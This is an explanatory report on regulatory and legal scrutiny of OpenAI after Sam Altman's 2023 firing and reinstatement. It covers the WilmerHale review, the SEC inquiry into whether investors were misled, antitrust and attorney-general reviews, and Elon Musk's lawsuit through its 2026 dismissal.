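# Regulatory and legal scrutiny of OpenAI around the 2024 WilmerHale review

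## The firing of Sam Altman and the review that followed, November to December 2023

OpenAI is the San Francisco artificial-intelligence company that makes the chatbot ChatGPT. On 17 November 2023 its board of directors fired the chief executive, Sam Altman, and four days later agreed to take him back. One condition of his return was an outside review of the firing, which the law firm WilmerHale carried out between December 2023 and March 2024. During those months the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which enforces US securities law, was investigating whether anyone had misled OpenAI's investors. Elon Musk, a co-founder who had left OpenAI's board in 2018, then sued the company and Altman. The review, the SEC investigation and the lawsuit were all open from 29 February to 8 March 2024.

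### A charity in charge of a business

OpenAI's founders set it up in 2015 as a tax-exempt nonprofit laboratory. Its stated mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence (AGI) benefits all of humanity. AGI here means a system that can match or exceed people at all economically valuable mental work. By 2019 OpenAI's leaders had concluded that donations would not pay for the computing power they needed. They estimated that building AGI would cost around $10 billion. According to OpenAI's *Why our structure must evolve to advance our mission*, they created a for-profit company controlled by the nonprofit and capped what investors and employees could earn from it.

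*The Untold Nonprofit Story of OpenAI*, by the nonprofit law scholars Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz (2024), traced how that control worked. The nonprofit owned OpenAI GP LLC, which had the power to run OpenAI LP as its general partner. Employees and outside investors held stakes in OpenAI LP. OpenAI GP LLC also managed OpenAI LLC, one level further down, where Microsoft held a minority share. The nonprofit's board therefore controlled everything beneath it. Investors had accepted this in writing, in an operating agreement for OpenAI LLC that advised them to view their money "in the spirit of a donation". The directors owed their fiduciary duties (the legal obligation to act for someone else's benefit) to the nonprofit and its charitable purposes, even though the business below had a reported value of $80 billion to $90 billion.

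Microsoft, the largest investor, put $13 billion into OpenAI through three deals, in 2019, 2021 and 2023, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), an account of the trial of Musk's suit. It got no seat on the board. It did get the right to approve certain "Major Decisions", according to a June 2019 OpenAI memo that the technology news site GeekWire found among the court exhibits. These included changes to the company's structure, distributions to partners, and any merger or dissolution. GeekWire's examples do not include hiring or dismissing the chief executive, and the board did not ask Microsoft before dismissing Altman in November 2023.

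### The firing

The board had six members that month, including Altman and its chair, Greg Brockman, who was also OpenAI's president. The others were Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, and three independent directors: Adam D'Angelo, who runs the question-and-answer site Quora; Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur; and Helen Toner, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. These six were the prior board. On 17 November, the four directors other than Altman and Brockman voted unanimously to remove Altman. They relied partly on a report Sutskever had prepared at other directors' request, in which, according to Piedmont Exedra, he accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying".

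The directors who fired Altman moved quickly and told almost no one beforehand. Mira Murati, the chief technology officer and their choice for interim chief executive, learned of the plan the night before. She called Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, ten to fifteen minutes before Altman heard.

OpenAI (2023) gave the public one sentence of explanation, saying that Altman "was not consistently candid in his communications with the board" and that this had hindered the board in doing its job. The directors gave no examples. The complaint concerned what Altman had told the people who supervised him on the charity's behalf, though many readers took it more broadly. It included no allegation about what he had told investors, customers or anyone else. A chief executive can withhold information from a board without telling investors anything false, and the reverse is also possible.

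Without examples, people guessed, sometimes about money. *Sam Altman is out as OpenAI CEO* (Robison, 2023) reported that day that theories were circulating and that one newsletter writer thought everyone wanted to know how fast OpenAI was burning cash. The question had some commercial relevance because OpenAI was then exploring a tender offer, in which employees would sell shares to investors.

Depositions in Musk's suit later provided an example of what the directors may have had in mind. Toner and McCauley testified that nobody had told them in advance about the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022, and that they found out from screenshots on social media. Altman responded that the product was a "research preview" of existing technology and that the board had been discussing a chat product for months, but he conceded that he had probably not emailed them about that release.

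### The terms of Altman's return

By Sunday 19 November the board had replaced Murati with a second interim chief executive, Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. That night Nadella announced that Microsoft was prepared to hire Altman and key members of his team. Nearly all of OpenAI's employees signed a letter threatening to quit unless the board reversed itself. The letter is strong evidence of Altman's leverage but weaker evidence about his conduct because, as Aprill, Chan Loui and Horwitz point out, the signatories had a financial interest in the company's valuation. Sutskever also changed sides, and testified in 2026 that he had feared the instability would destroy OpenAI.

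Late on 21 November the company announced a deal in principle for Altman to return as chief executive, and Axios' *Sam Altman to return as OpenAI CEO* (2023) set out the terms the same night. Toner, McCauley and Sutskever would leave the board, and D'Angelo would stay. Bret Taylor, a former co-chief executive of the software company Salesforce, would join as chair, and Larry Summers, a former US treasury secretary, would join as a director. Neither Altman nor Brockman regained a board seat at this stage. The three directors were to recruit up to six more, and Microsoft soon gained a non-voting observer on the board.

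The deal also included an independent investigation. Altman's side had at first wanted him reinstated and every sitting director gone, according to people close to OpenAI and its board who spoke to the newsletter Platformer. Platformer's *The OpenAI saga isn’t over just yet* reports that by holding out for a few days, the departing directors won the investigation, D'Angelo's place on the board and some say over the new members. An unnamed source told the newspaper The Day that the investigation would cover all aspects of recent events, including Altman's role. Nobody appears to have secured a promise to publish the results, and Platformer wrote within days that there was no guarantee they would become public.

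### Who chose the reviewers

Altman helped choose the people who would oversee the investigation of his own firing. He discussed possible directors with Nadella and two other Microsoft executives in a text thread on 21 November, which became an exhibit in Musk's suit. Nadella objected to Diane Greene and Bing Gordon because of their ties to Microsoft's competitors, as he acknowledged on the stand. By evening Altman was proposing a board of Taylor, Summers and D'Angelo, with himself as chief executive and Taylor handling the investigation.

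It is debatable how much this compromised the review. Musk's lawyers picked the exhibits to support his case. According to GeekWire's *Strong, strong no*, Nadella testified that Altman had started the discussion and that the board was free to ignore Microsoft's suggestions. *Microsoft CEO testifies in Oakland trial, defends partnership with OpenAI*, from California Insider, reports Taylor's testimony that the outgoing board had technically appointed the new one. Taylor and Summers had written much the same in The Economist in 2024 in a reply to Toner and McCauley, which the forum post *OpenAI Helen Toner Speaks* reproduces. Platformer reports that the prior board had also considered Taylor for a seat before these events.

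Summers was not a safe choice for Altman either. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, warned Altman in the thread that "your future would be decided by Larry". Smith thought Summers was clever but mercurial, and considered the arrangement too risky. Altman said, without enthusiasm, that he would accept it. The texts therefore show that the choice was negotiated, and that Altman, the subject of the investigation, had a say and perhaps a veto but could not choose freely. A more serious concern seems to be that Taylor and Summers owed their seats to a settlement whose central term was Altman's return. A finding that he had to go would have undone that settlement.

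In their messages to staff in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board*, Altman said he expected all three directors to oversee the review, while Taylor promised an independent committee of the board. The resulting Special Committee consisted of only Taylor and Summers, which kept D'Angelo, who had voted for the firing, from judging his own decision. The committee interviewed several law firms and retained WilmerHale on 8 December 2023, with the partners Anjan Sahni and Hallie B. Levin in charge.

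According to the summary of findings that OpenAI published when the review ended, WilmerHale's mandate was to review "the events concerning" Altman's termination as chief executive and his and Brockman's removal from the board. In practice, the firm looked at management and governance problems that people had raised with the prior board, and at further issues it discovered during the review. The findings also mention investors, who were not part of the stated mandate.

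### Three kinds of inquiry

WilmerHale worked for the Special Committee and reported to it, not to the public. The firm had no power over anyone outside OpenAI. The SEC and Musk were in different positions, and the table gives the general rules in the United States. A subpoena is a legally enforceable demand for documents or testimony, and discovery is the stage of a lawsuit when the parties must hand over evidence.

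| | Company's own review by outside counsel | Regulator's civil investigation | Private lawsuit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who starts it | The company or a committee of its board | The agency, often after a tip or a news report | A person or company with a legal grievance |
| What question it answers | Whatever the client asks | Whether someone broke the laws the agency enforces; in an SEC case of this type, whether investors got false or misleading information | Whether the defendant breached a legal duty, and what remedy the plaintiff should get |
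| What it can compel | Nothing from outsiders; the company can tell its own staff to cooperate | Documents and sworn testimony, by subpoena, with a court to enforce it | Documents and sworn testimony from the other side and, by subpoena, from third parties, once the case reaches discovery |
| What becomes public | What the client chooses to release | Usually nothing unless the agency brings or settles a case | The complaint and most filings, plus the evidence at trial, except what the judge seals |

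Legal privilege lets a client withhold communications with its lawyers, and much of the lawyers' work, from regulators and opponents. A company that hires a law firm to investigate can therefore usually keep the interview notes and the lawyers' conclusions private. But privilege does not cover the underlying facts, and ordinary business emails do not become privileged because a lawyer later reads them. WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents, and a regulator or plaintiff with the right to request documents could in principle have requested many of the same ones from OpenAI.

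The text thread about the new directors became public only through Musk's suit, in a batch of more than 200 documents that GeekWire reviewed in the months before the 2026 trial. The names of the rejected candidates remained blacked out until Nadella testified in May 2026, more than two years after WilmerHale finished its review.

### Timeline, 17 November 2023 to 8 March 2024

- **17 November 2023:** The prior board fires Altman and removes Brockman as chair; Brockman resigns from the company hours later.
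- **18 November:** Microsoft prepares a new subsidiary that could take in Altman and his colleagues.
- **19 November:** Shear replaces Murati as interim chief executive, and Nadella offers jobs to Altman and his team.
- **21 November:** OpenAI announces a deal in principle for Altman's return, with a new board and an independent investigation.
- **Late November:** Altman resumes his post, and Taylor promises a committee to oversee the review.
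- **8 December:** The Special Committee retains WilmerHale.
- **December:** The SEC sends OpenAI a subpoena, which does not become public until February.
- **Early 2024:** The tender offer closes at a valuation above $80 billion.
- **28 February 2024:** The Wall Street Journal reports the SEC inquiry.
- **29 February:** Musk sues OpenAI and Altman.
- **8 March:** OpenAI releases the published summary and announces that Altman will rejoin the board.

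## The SEC inquiry and other official questions, from November 2023

OpenAI executives faced questions from officials before the Special Committee hired WilmerHale. Quartz, drawing on Wall Street Journal reporting, wrote that the US attorney's office in Manhattan and other authorities questioned executives in November 2023 about the prior board's accusation that Altman had not been "consistently candid". The Manhattan office prosecutes federal crimes, including many of the country's biggest securities frauds. TheWrap's *Regulators Probe Whether OpenAI CEO Shuffle Misled Investors* says the Journal described the office's inquiry as ongoing in late February 2024 but could not say what the Justice Department was investigating, which is still unknown. No charge against OpenAI or Altman appears to have followed.

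### What the Wall Street Journal reported

On 28 February 2024 the Wall Street Journal reported that the SEC had opened a civil investigation into whether OpenAI's investors had been misled. According to a long extract from the article reproduced by OODA Loop, a security-analysis site, SEC officials in New York were running the investigation and had sent OpenAI a subpoena in December. They wanted internal records from current and former officials and directors, and had asked some senior people at the company to preserve documents. They were particularly interested in Altman's internal communications.

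SEC staff generally need a formal order of investigation before they can issue subpoenas, so by December the matter had probably gone beyond informal questions. But such an order requires only a reason to think that someone may have broken the law.

The Journal attributed its account to unnamed people familiar with the investigation. Some of them called the investigation a predictable response to the prior board's statement in November. One said the SEC had not pointed to any specific statement or communication by Altman that it considered misleading. Both remarks are plausible, but anyone on OpenAI's side would have had reason to make them. The second comes from a single person, and the SEC does not have to tell a company its theory of the case while still collecting documents.

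Coverage by many other outlets added little confirmation. *US SEC probes whether OpenAI investors were misled* (2024), a Reuters article in BusinessLIVE, and *US SEC Probes Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled, WSJ Says* (2024), a Bloomberg article in Bloomberg Law, both credit the Journal for the main facts. When Reuters asked for comment, the SEC declined, and OpenAI and Microsoft did not immediately respond.

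Other outlets also changed some details of the Journal's report. Quartz wrote that the SEC had reportedly been "unable" to point to a misleading statement, which is a stronger claim than saying it had not pointed to one. TheWrap described the question as whether Altman's ouster and return had misled investors. The Journal's wording was broader and did not specify who might have misled investors or about what.

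### How fraud law applies to a private company

OpenAI's shares did not trade on an exchange, but the law against securities fraud still applied to it. Section 10(b) of the Securities Exchange Act of 1934 prohibits deception in connection with the purchase or sale of securities, and explicitly covers unlisted ones. The SEC's Rule 10b-5, which implements that section, prohibits false statements of material fact and half-truths, which mislead by omitting a material fact. The SEC has used these provisions against private companies before. In 2018, it accused the blood-testing company Theranos of raising more than $700 million by deceiving investors.

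OpenAI's capped returns and its warning to investors to view their money in the spirit of a donation probably don't stop the investments from counting as securities. US courts generally treat money put into a common venture, in the hope of profiting from other people's work, as an investment in a security. The warning would, however, make it hard for an investor to complain of not knowing that the mission came before profit.

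To win a case under Rule 10b-5, the SEC has to prove the following:

- **A material misstatement or half-truth.** A fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Pure silence is not enough, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* in April 2024.
- **Intent or recklessness.** The speaker must have meant to deceive or, as the lower courts read the law, have recklessly disregarded the truth. An honest mistake does not count.
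- **A link to a trade.** The deception must have occurred in connection with someone buying or selling securities.

The SEC does not have to show that any investor relied on the statement or lost money, while a private plaintiff normally has to show both. The SEC can also use section 17(a) of the Securities Act of 1933, which covers the offer and sale of securities. Some claims under that section require only negligence.

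### The tender offer as a test case

The Journal connected the tender offer more closely with the inquiry than any other transaction. Bloomberg, as cited by TheWrap, put the valuation at $86 billion. OpenAI officials pitched the sale to investors while the SEC was investigating, according to an extract in the American Bankruptcy Institute's news item *SEC Investigating Whether OpenAI Investors Were Misled*. The employees were the sellers, but that would not protect the officials, because Rule 10b-5 can apply to anyone who makes a misleading statement in connection with a trade, even if that person sells nothing.

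The prior board's complaint was about what Altman told directors. To turn it into a fraud case over this sale, the SEC would have to take several further steps:

1. Find a statement that reached the buyers, for example in an offering document, a presentation or a call. A false statement made only to directors would not do.
2. Show that it was false or misleading at the time.
3. Show that a reasonable buyer would have cared, given everything else that was known about OpenAI.
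4. Show that the speaker knew it was misleading or recklessly ignored the risk.
5. Connect the statement to the sale of the shares.

The launch of ChatGPT, for example, caught Toner and McCauley by surprise. That may be relevant to Altman's dealings with the board, but it does not support a claim that these buyers were defrauded. By early 2024 the buyers all knew that ChatGPT existed, and the directors' surprise did not make anything in a sales pitch false.

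A hidden conflict of interest could support a stronger case. Suppose a chief executive hid a personal stake in a supplier from the directors, and the offering document assured buyers that the board had reviewed all executives' outside interests. That assurance would be false because the directors did not know about the stake, and the chief executive's emails might prove that he or she knew it was false. There is no public evidence that anything like this happened in OpenAI's tender offer, but the example helps explain the SEC's reported interest in internal messages and in records from former directors. Investigators could compare what Altman told the board with what investors heard and with what he knew.

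A case over the tender offer would be even harder to make because the buyers completed their purchases after the prior board had publicly accused Altman of a lack of candor. Investors who put money in before November 2023 could argue more plausibly that they lacked information, though again only if someone had told them something misleading. OpenAI later denied in its published summary that concerns about statements to investors led to the firing.

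The buyers may not have known about the December subpoena, which became public only after the sale had closed. It is not known whether OpenAI told them privately. Keeping quiet about a subpoena is not automatically fraud, but it could become fraud if, for example, a company also assured buyers that it knew of no government investigation.

### What became of the inquiry

There is no public record that the SEC inquiry has ended. As of December 2026, there appears to be no public settlement, closing letter or court filing about it, and no public charge against OpenAI or Altman.

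OpenAI's plan to sell shares to the public could eventually lead it to disclose more about the SEC inquiry. *OpenAI signals potential stock market debut while weighing private-company advantages* (Wehner, 2026) reported on 8 June that the company had confidentially submitted an S-1, the registration statement for a public offering, to the SEC. Confidential submission lets SEC staff review a draft before investors see it. The public version would have to describe material legal proceedings, including any that the company knows a government authority is contemplating, but it might not mention an investigation that had closed without charges.

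That version is not imminent. In September OpenAI ruled out going public in 2026, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). By 1 December it expected to go public in the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026).

SEC investigations are confidential by default, so the agency can close a case without telling the public. If staff decide not to recommend charges, they can send the company a letter saying so, but the letter does not declare the company innocent. The SEC does not normally publish these letters, and a private company has no general duty to publish one it receives.

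The SEC closed its investigation of the electric-car startup Fisker, for example, in September 2025, about a year after opening it. The news site TechCrunch found out only the following January, through a freedom-of-information request (O'Kane, 2026, *The SEC closed its investigation into Fisker*). The SEC replied that it had found 21.7 gigabytes of records, which suggested that the investigation was over, because the agency does not usually release records from open investigations. A follow-up email confirmed the closure. A similar request about OpenAI might settle whether that inquiry is still open, though it would not necessarily reveal why the SEC closed it, if it has.

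The inquiry probably ended without action. Three years have passed since the subpoena, and the Journal noted that the SEC often closes investigations without accusing anyone. That would be only weak evidence that investors were told nothing misleading. Staff may have found no false statement, found one they could not prove was deliberate, or had other priorities, especially after the agency's leadership changed in 2025. The SEC could also still bring a case. It generally has five years to seek civil penalties, so the deadline for statements made during the tender offer would fall in late 2028 or early 2029.

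In September 2026, the SEC brought a fraud case involving OpenAI investors, but OpenAI was not the defendant. InvestmentNews' *SEC accuses fund advisor of defrauding SpaceX, OpenAI investors* (2026) reports that the agency accused Meyer Global Management, a New York advisory firm, and its owner of misappropriating at least $1.27 million from private funds tied to SpaceX and OpenAI. The complaint alleges that they sent investors false account statements. The Journal reported that the SEC had not identified a specific communication of this kind to investors in Altman's case.

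### Competition reviews of the Microsoft partnership

Competition authorities were also examining OpenAI in early 2024, but they were asking how much power Microsoft had over it, not whether anyone had deceived investors. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) began gathering views in December 2023, citing the recent upheaval in OpenAI's governance. The European Commission said the next month that it was checking whether it could review Microsoft's investment under EU merger rules. It concluded in 2024 that it could not, because Microsoft had not acquired lasting control. In March 2025, the CMA found that Microsoft had material influence over OpenAI but had not gained control of its commercial policy, so the partnership did not qualify for a merger investigation. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission ordered Microsoft, OpenAI and several other companies in January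 2024 to hand over information about AI partnerships. A staff report a year later described possible harms to competition but did not accuse the companies of breaking the law.

### The attorneys general and Congress

State attorneys general had separate authority over OpenAI because they oversee charities. OpenAI is based in California and incorporated in Delaware, and both states' attorneys general examined its restructuring plan. The Markup (2025) reported that California's office had asked about the plan, asset transfers and the value of OpenAI's assets. The investigation took a year and a half, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Issues Statement on OpenAI’s Recapitalization Plan* (2025). It ended on 28 October 2025 with concessions from OpenAI on charitable assets and safety and a promise to stay in California. Delaware's attorney general announced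 the same day that she did not object.

The agreement left the nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, in control of a new for-profit corporation. It also required the Foundation to add a director who did not sit on the for-profit's board. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical campaign site, acknowledges that OpenAI met this condition in September 2026 by appointing the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. But it objects that only two of the Foundation's eleven directors are now separate from the company they are supposed to supervise. Directors with duties to both bodies may have to choose between the charity's mission and the investors' returns, which is a version of the problem the prior board faced.

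On 8 May 2026 the House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Altman about his personal investments, citing a Journal report that the prior board had wanted to remove him partly because it knew so little about them. It also cited reporting that he had proposed that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion, a fusion company in which he had invested $375 million. The deal would have valued Helion at around $35 billion, more than six times its earlier value. The committee asked for documents going back to 2015 and for a briefing on the audit committee that OpenAI's new board had reportedly set up to review such conflicts.

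Four days later, ten attorneys general wrote to the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins. Montana led the group, and the West Virginia Attorney General's *Attorney General McCuskey, coalition of AGs urge SEC to review OpenAI* lists the others as West Virginia, Alabama, Arkansas, Florida, Idaho, Iowa, Louisiana, Nebraska and Oklahoma. The attorneys general accused Altman of "a history of self-dealing" and asked for especially strict scrutiny of OpenAI's filings. Their main practical worry was public pensions. They argued that state funds would probably become "forced buyers" of OpenAI's stock once it entered the pooled investments those funds hold, according to Bloomberg Law's *State Legal Leaders Seek SEC Probe of OpenAI’s Public Offering* (2026).

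The ten were asking about future disclosures, so their letter is not evidence that the 2023 inquiry had found anything. But going public would greatly increase the legal risk from the conflicts they described. A registration statement must disclose significant transactions between the company and its executives. If it omits a material one, buyers can sue the company under section 11 of the Securities Act without proving intent to deceive.

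## Elon Musk's lawsuit, from February 2024 to the 2026 verdict

Musk sued Altman, Brockman and eight OpenAI entities in San Francisco Superior Court on 29 February 2024. His case rested on what he called the Founding Agreement. According to his *Complaint* (2024), he, Altman and Brockman had agreed in 2015 that OpenAI would be a nonprofit, would develop AGI for humanity's benefit rather than shareholders' profit, and would share its technology openly unless safety required otherwise. Musk said he had given more than $44 million between 2016 and September 2020 on that understanding, though reports of the later trial put the figure at $38 million.

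### The five claims

| Claim | What it means | What Musk alleged |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Breach of contract | One side broke a binding agreement | OpenAI licensed GPT-4 exclusively to Microsoft, kept its design secret and gave Microsoft a seat on the board |
| Promissory estoppel | Someone relied on a promise and lost by it, so fairness requires a remedy even without a contract | He gave money and time because the defendants promised an open nonprofit |
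| Breach of fiduciary duty | Someone with a duty to act for another's benefit failed to do so | The defendants spent his donations on purposes he had not given them for |
| Unfair competition | A business broke California's ban on unfair or deceptive practices | OpenAI raised donations under false pretenses |
| Accounting | The plaintiff needs a court to make the defendant show where money went | Only OpenAI knew how it had used the donations and the technology they paid for |

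The "seat" in the contract claim was Microsoft's place as a non-voting observer, which Musk's lawyers described more accurately elsewhere in the same document.

Musk wanted the court to make OpenAI keep its research and technology available to the public, and to stop OpenAI from using the nonprofit's assets to enrich Altman, Brockman, Microsoft or anyone else in particular. He also asked for repayment and damages, and promised to give any damages to charity.

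### Why it mattered whether GPT-4 was AGI

Musk's most unusual request was for a ruling that GPT-4, the model OpenAI had released in March 2023, was AGI. He wanted the same ruling on Q*, an unreleased OpenAI project known mainly from a Reuters report.

The request depended on a limit in Microsoft's license. In September 2020 OpenAI had given Microsoft an exclusive license to GPT-3, an earlier model, but its terms with Microsoft covered only technology short of AGI. The nonprofit's board was responsible for deciding when OpenAI had reached AGI. If GPT-4 qualified as AGI, Microsoft had no right to the model, even though it had already built GPT-4 into its Office software. Musk argued that a court had to decide because the new directors would keep putting off the decision.

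Musk's evidence that GPT-4 was AGI was mixed. The model had scored in the 90th percentile on the Uniform Bar Exam, and Microsoft's own researchers had written that one could reasonably view it as an early but "still incomplete" version of AGI. Musk defined AGI loosely, as a machine with human-like intelligence across a wide variety of tasks. GPT-4 did not meet the stricter definition on OpenAI's website, which was a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work.

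This first suit also had a procedural problem because Microsoft was not a defendant, and courts are reluctant to take away a company's contract rights when it is not there to defend them.

### What Musk alleged about the firing and the new board

Musk used the events of November 2023 mainly to argue that nobody could now trust the board to make the AGI decision. He described the prior board as a deliberate safeguard, with several members who knew AI policy and had no financial stake in the company. In his account, Altman and Brockman worked with Microsoft to force out a majority of the directors, and Altman then hand-picked replacements whom Microsoft approved. Musk called the new board "captured, conflicted, and compliant."

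He also described the pressure on the old directors. A lawyer for OpenAI had warned Toner that they could face claims from investors if the company failed. Microsoft had paid only a fraction of a promised $10 billion and supplied the computing power that OpenAI depended on.

Musk made some of the most serious allegations "on information and belief", a phrase lawyers use for claims their client believes but cannot vouch for first-hand. One was that Altman chose the new directors. Altman's text messages with Microsoft executives, which emerged later, support this only in part. Another was that a breakthrough toward AGI had helped cause Altman's firing. Musk cited news reports about Q* to support this claim.

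The complaint does not mention WilmerHale, the Special Committee or any investigation by the new board, although OpenAI had announced the review three months earlier. In the closest passage, Musk wrote that the public was "still in the dark" about what the prior board's "deliberative review process" had revealed, a process OpenAI had mentioned in its statement on the firing.

Musk also complained that OpenAI had refused to give the magazine Wired its governing documents, financial statements and conflict-of-interest rules. He argued that these could help explain Altman's firing and show whether the board could control Altman's use of OpenAI for his own benefit. As an example, he cited a 2019 letter of intent to buy $51 million of chips from a startup in which Altman had invested.

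Musk asked the court for an accounting of donations and the technology built with them, but he did not ask it to release the WilmerHale review's findings or the documents Wired had wanted.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI first replied publicly, in a 5 March post by five of its co-founders that quoted their old emails with Musk (OpenAI, 2024). One of the five was Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman less than four months earlier.

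They wrote that in late 2017 they and Musk had decided to create a for-profit entity, but Musk had wanted majority ownership, initial control of the board and the post of chief executive. When they refused, he suggested merging OpenAI into Tesla. In February 2018 he forwarded an email proposing that OpenAI use Tesla as its "cash cow" and called the idea "exactly right".

Musk answered "Yup" to another email, in which Sutskever told him that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI, and that it was fine not to share the science.

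The "Yup" email seriously weakens Musk's claim about the half of the Founding Agreement that concerned open technology. The emails about a for-profit are less decisive. They make it hard for Musk to argue that he opposed any for-profit on principle, but agreeing to discuss one he would control is different from consenting to one controlled by others.

The next day, OpenAI's lawyers requested a specialist judge in *Defendants' Application for Complex Designation* (2024). In it, they denied that Musk had any agreement with OpenAI and called the Founding Agreement "a fiction Musk has conjured". They said he was suing to help his own AI business, xAI, and would use discovery to get a competitor's confidential records and technology.

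Musk had a commercial interest in the suit, since an order making OpenAI publish its technology would have helped every competitor, including his company xAI. But a plaintiff's motive is not usually a defense to a breach of contract claim, and a court can limit who sees trade secrets in discovery. OpenAI's stronger argument was that no contract existed.

### Was there a Founding Agreement?

California courts can piece a contract together from several writings or infer one from how people behaved, so it does not have to be a single signed document. The plaintiff still has to show that both sides agreed to the same reasonably definite terms and that each gave something in return. Each of Musk's documents supplies only some of these elements.

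- **The certificate of incorporation, December 2015.** It dedicated OpenAI's property irrevocably to charitable purposes and ruled out organizing the corporation for private gain. But it was a filing with the state of Delaware, made no promise to Musk and did not mention his money. On openness, it committed OpenAI only to "seek to" open-source its technology "when applicable".
- **The emails of mid-2015.** In June Altman proposed a lab whose technology a foundation would own and use "for the good of the world", and Musk replied "Agree on all." That looks like an offer and an acceptance. However, the passages Musk relied on did not set out what he would contribute or forbid a for-profit subsidiary. A month earlier Altman had suggested that the nonprofit's staff should get "startup-like compensation".
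- **The emails of 2017.** When Brockman and others suggested becoming a for-profit, Musk told them to leave or "continue with OpenAI as a nonprofit". He said he would stop funding them until they made a firm commitment to stay. Altman replied that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure. Brockman and Sutskever said they would spend the next year raising money for it.

The 2017 exchange is probably Musk's best evidence because it connects his money to the nonprofit structure. He gave about $3.5 million the following year. But expressing enthusiasm for that structure is not a promise to keep it forever, and a commitment to a year of fundraising would not obviously have prevented OpenAI from adding a for-profit arm in 2019.

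Musk's reaction to that for-profit arm also weakens his case. By his own account, he asked Altman to make clear that Musk had no financial interest in it, then donated another $3.48 million to the nonprofit that year. A donor who believed OpenAI had just broken a contract would more likely have objected or stopped giving.

On 27 March OpenAI filed a demurrer, which asks a judge to throw out a case because the plaintiff would lose even if every fact alleged were true. Local News Matters, a Bay Area news site, reported that OpenAI called the agreement "make-believe". Musk answered that the certificate and emails together formed a contract, citing an earlier case in which a corporate charter had supported a contract claim. He added that any doubt about the facts should wait until after discovery. OpenAI separately asked the judge to strike the request for a ruling on Q*, saying Musk did not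 know what it was and that courts should not decide hypothetical questions.

Outside opinion was divided. Fortune (2024) judged the claims unlikely to succeed the day after Musk filed them. The Local News Matters reporter, who had practiced law for more than 35 years, thought OpenAI was unlikely to win completely at this early stage, because a judge must assume the plaintiff's facts are true and often lets the plaintiff try again.

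The fiduciary claim did not need a contract. It relied on section 17510.8 of California's Business and Professions Code, which requires a charity to use donations for the purposes it declared when asking for them. This fits OpenAI's founding documents better than a contract claim does, since they state a clear purpose even if they contain no promise to Musk. But state attorneys general usually enforce such duties, and courts often turn away donors who try to do it themselves. A version of this theory eventually reached trial.

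### From state court to federal court

Musk withdrew the state case on 11 June 2024, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it, so no judge in that case ruled on these arguments. He remained free to sue again, and he did so in federal court on 5 August.

Musk's first suit mostly alleged broken promises. His federal *Complaint* (2024) led with promissory fraud, meaning that the defendants never intended to keep their promises. He also accused them of racketeering under RICO, a law Congress passed to fight organized crime. The complaint still included contract claims, but lower on the list.

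In November, the *First Amended Complaint* (Musk and Zilis, 2024) expanded the case to 26 claims. It added Shivon Zilis, a former OpenAI director, and xAI as plaintiffs, and Microsoft as a defendant. xAI's joining lent support to OpenAI's charge that a competitor was behind the suit.

Musk also asked the court to block OpenAI's planned restructuring while the case continued. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers refused in March 2025 but offered an early trial. Musk's lawyer, Marc Toberoff, said they would accept the early trial, according to Law360's *Musk Fails To Block OpenAI From Turning Into For-Profit Entity*.

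Most of Musk's claims were gone by April 2026, when OpenAI (2026) told the court that only four remained for trial against the OpenAI defendants: fraud, constructive fraud, unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust. The judge had dismissed three others that Musk tried to bring on the nonprofit's behalf, ruling that he lacked standing. Musk dropped both fraud claims days before the trial, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*.

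That left two claims against OpenAI and its leaders. Musk alleged that they had breached a charitable trust by diverting the charity's assets from their purpose, and that they had been unjustly enriched by gaining money they could not fairly keep. He also accused Microsoft of aiding the breach of trust. No contract claim survived, so the jury did not have to decide whether there was a Founding Agreement.

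Musk's demands had also changed. He no longer needed a ruling on whether GPT-4 was AGI. He now wanted the court to undo the for-profit conversion, remove Altman and Brockman, and award hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI objected on 10 April that he had abandoned the only remedy he had pursued and could not substitute others just before trial.

### The verdict

The trial opened in Oakland on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide unanimously that Musk had sued too late.

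The jury was advisory. Judges traditionally decide claims such as breach of trust, though a federal judge may ask a jury for its view of the facts. Daily Sabah's *OpenAI wins courtroom battle as jury rejects Musk lawsuit* reported that Gonzalez Rogers had said beforehand that she would probably follow the jury's recommendation on timing. She accepted it the same day and dismissed the claims, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the finding (Michigan Public, 2026) and that she had been "prepared to dismiss on the spot" (Fortune, 2026). Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* reported that a written ruling would follow. It is unclear whether she has since given fuller reasons.

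A statute of limitations sets a deadline for suing, which generally runs from when the plaintiff knows, or should know, enough to suspect a wrong. The tech site devtake gave cut-off dates of 5 August 2021, 5 August 2022 and 14 November 2021 for the three claims. A claim was too late if Musk had reason to sue before its cut-off date. The first two dates are three and two years before Musk filed the federal suit. The third is three years before the amended complaint, so it presumably applied to the claim against Microsoft.

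The public record largely supports the jury's finding. OpenAI announced its for-profit arm in March 2019 and its exclusive license to Microsoft in September 2020. Musk knew about both, and that September he complained on Twitter that Microsoft had essentially captured OpenAI. In his first complaint he dated the breach to 2023, when OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret and most of the prior board left. That date was reasonable for a claim about GPT-4 or the board, but harder to defend for a claim about turning a charity into a business.

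Musk would probably have lost even if he had not withdrawn the state suit. Counting the three-year limit back from 29 February 2024 would have moved the cut-off about five months earlier, but the for-profit arm, the license and his own complaint all came before the earlier cut-off too.

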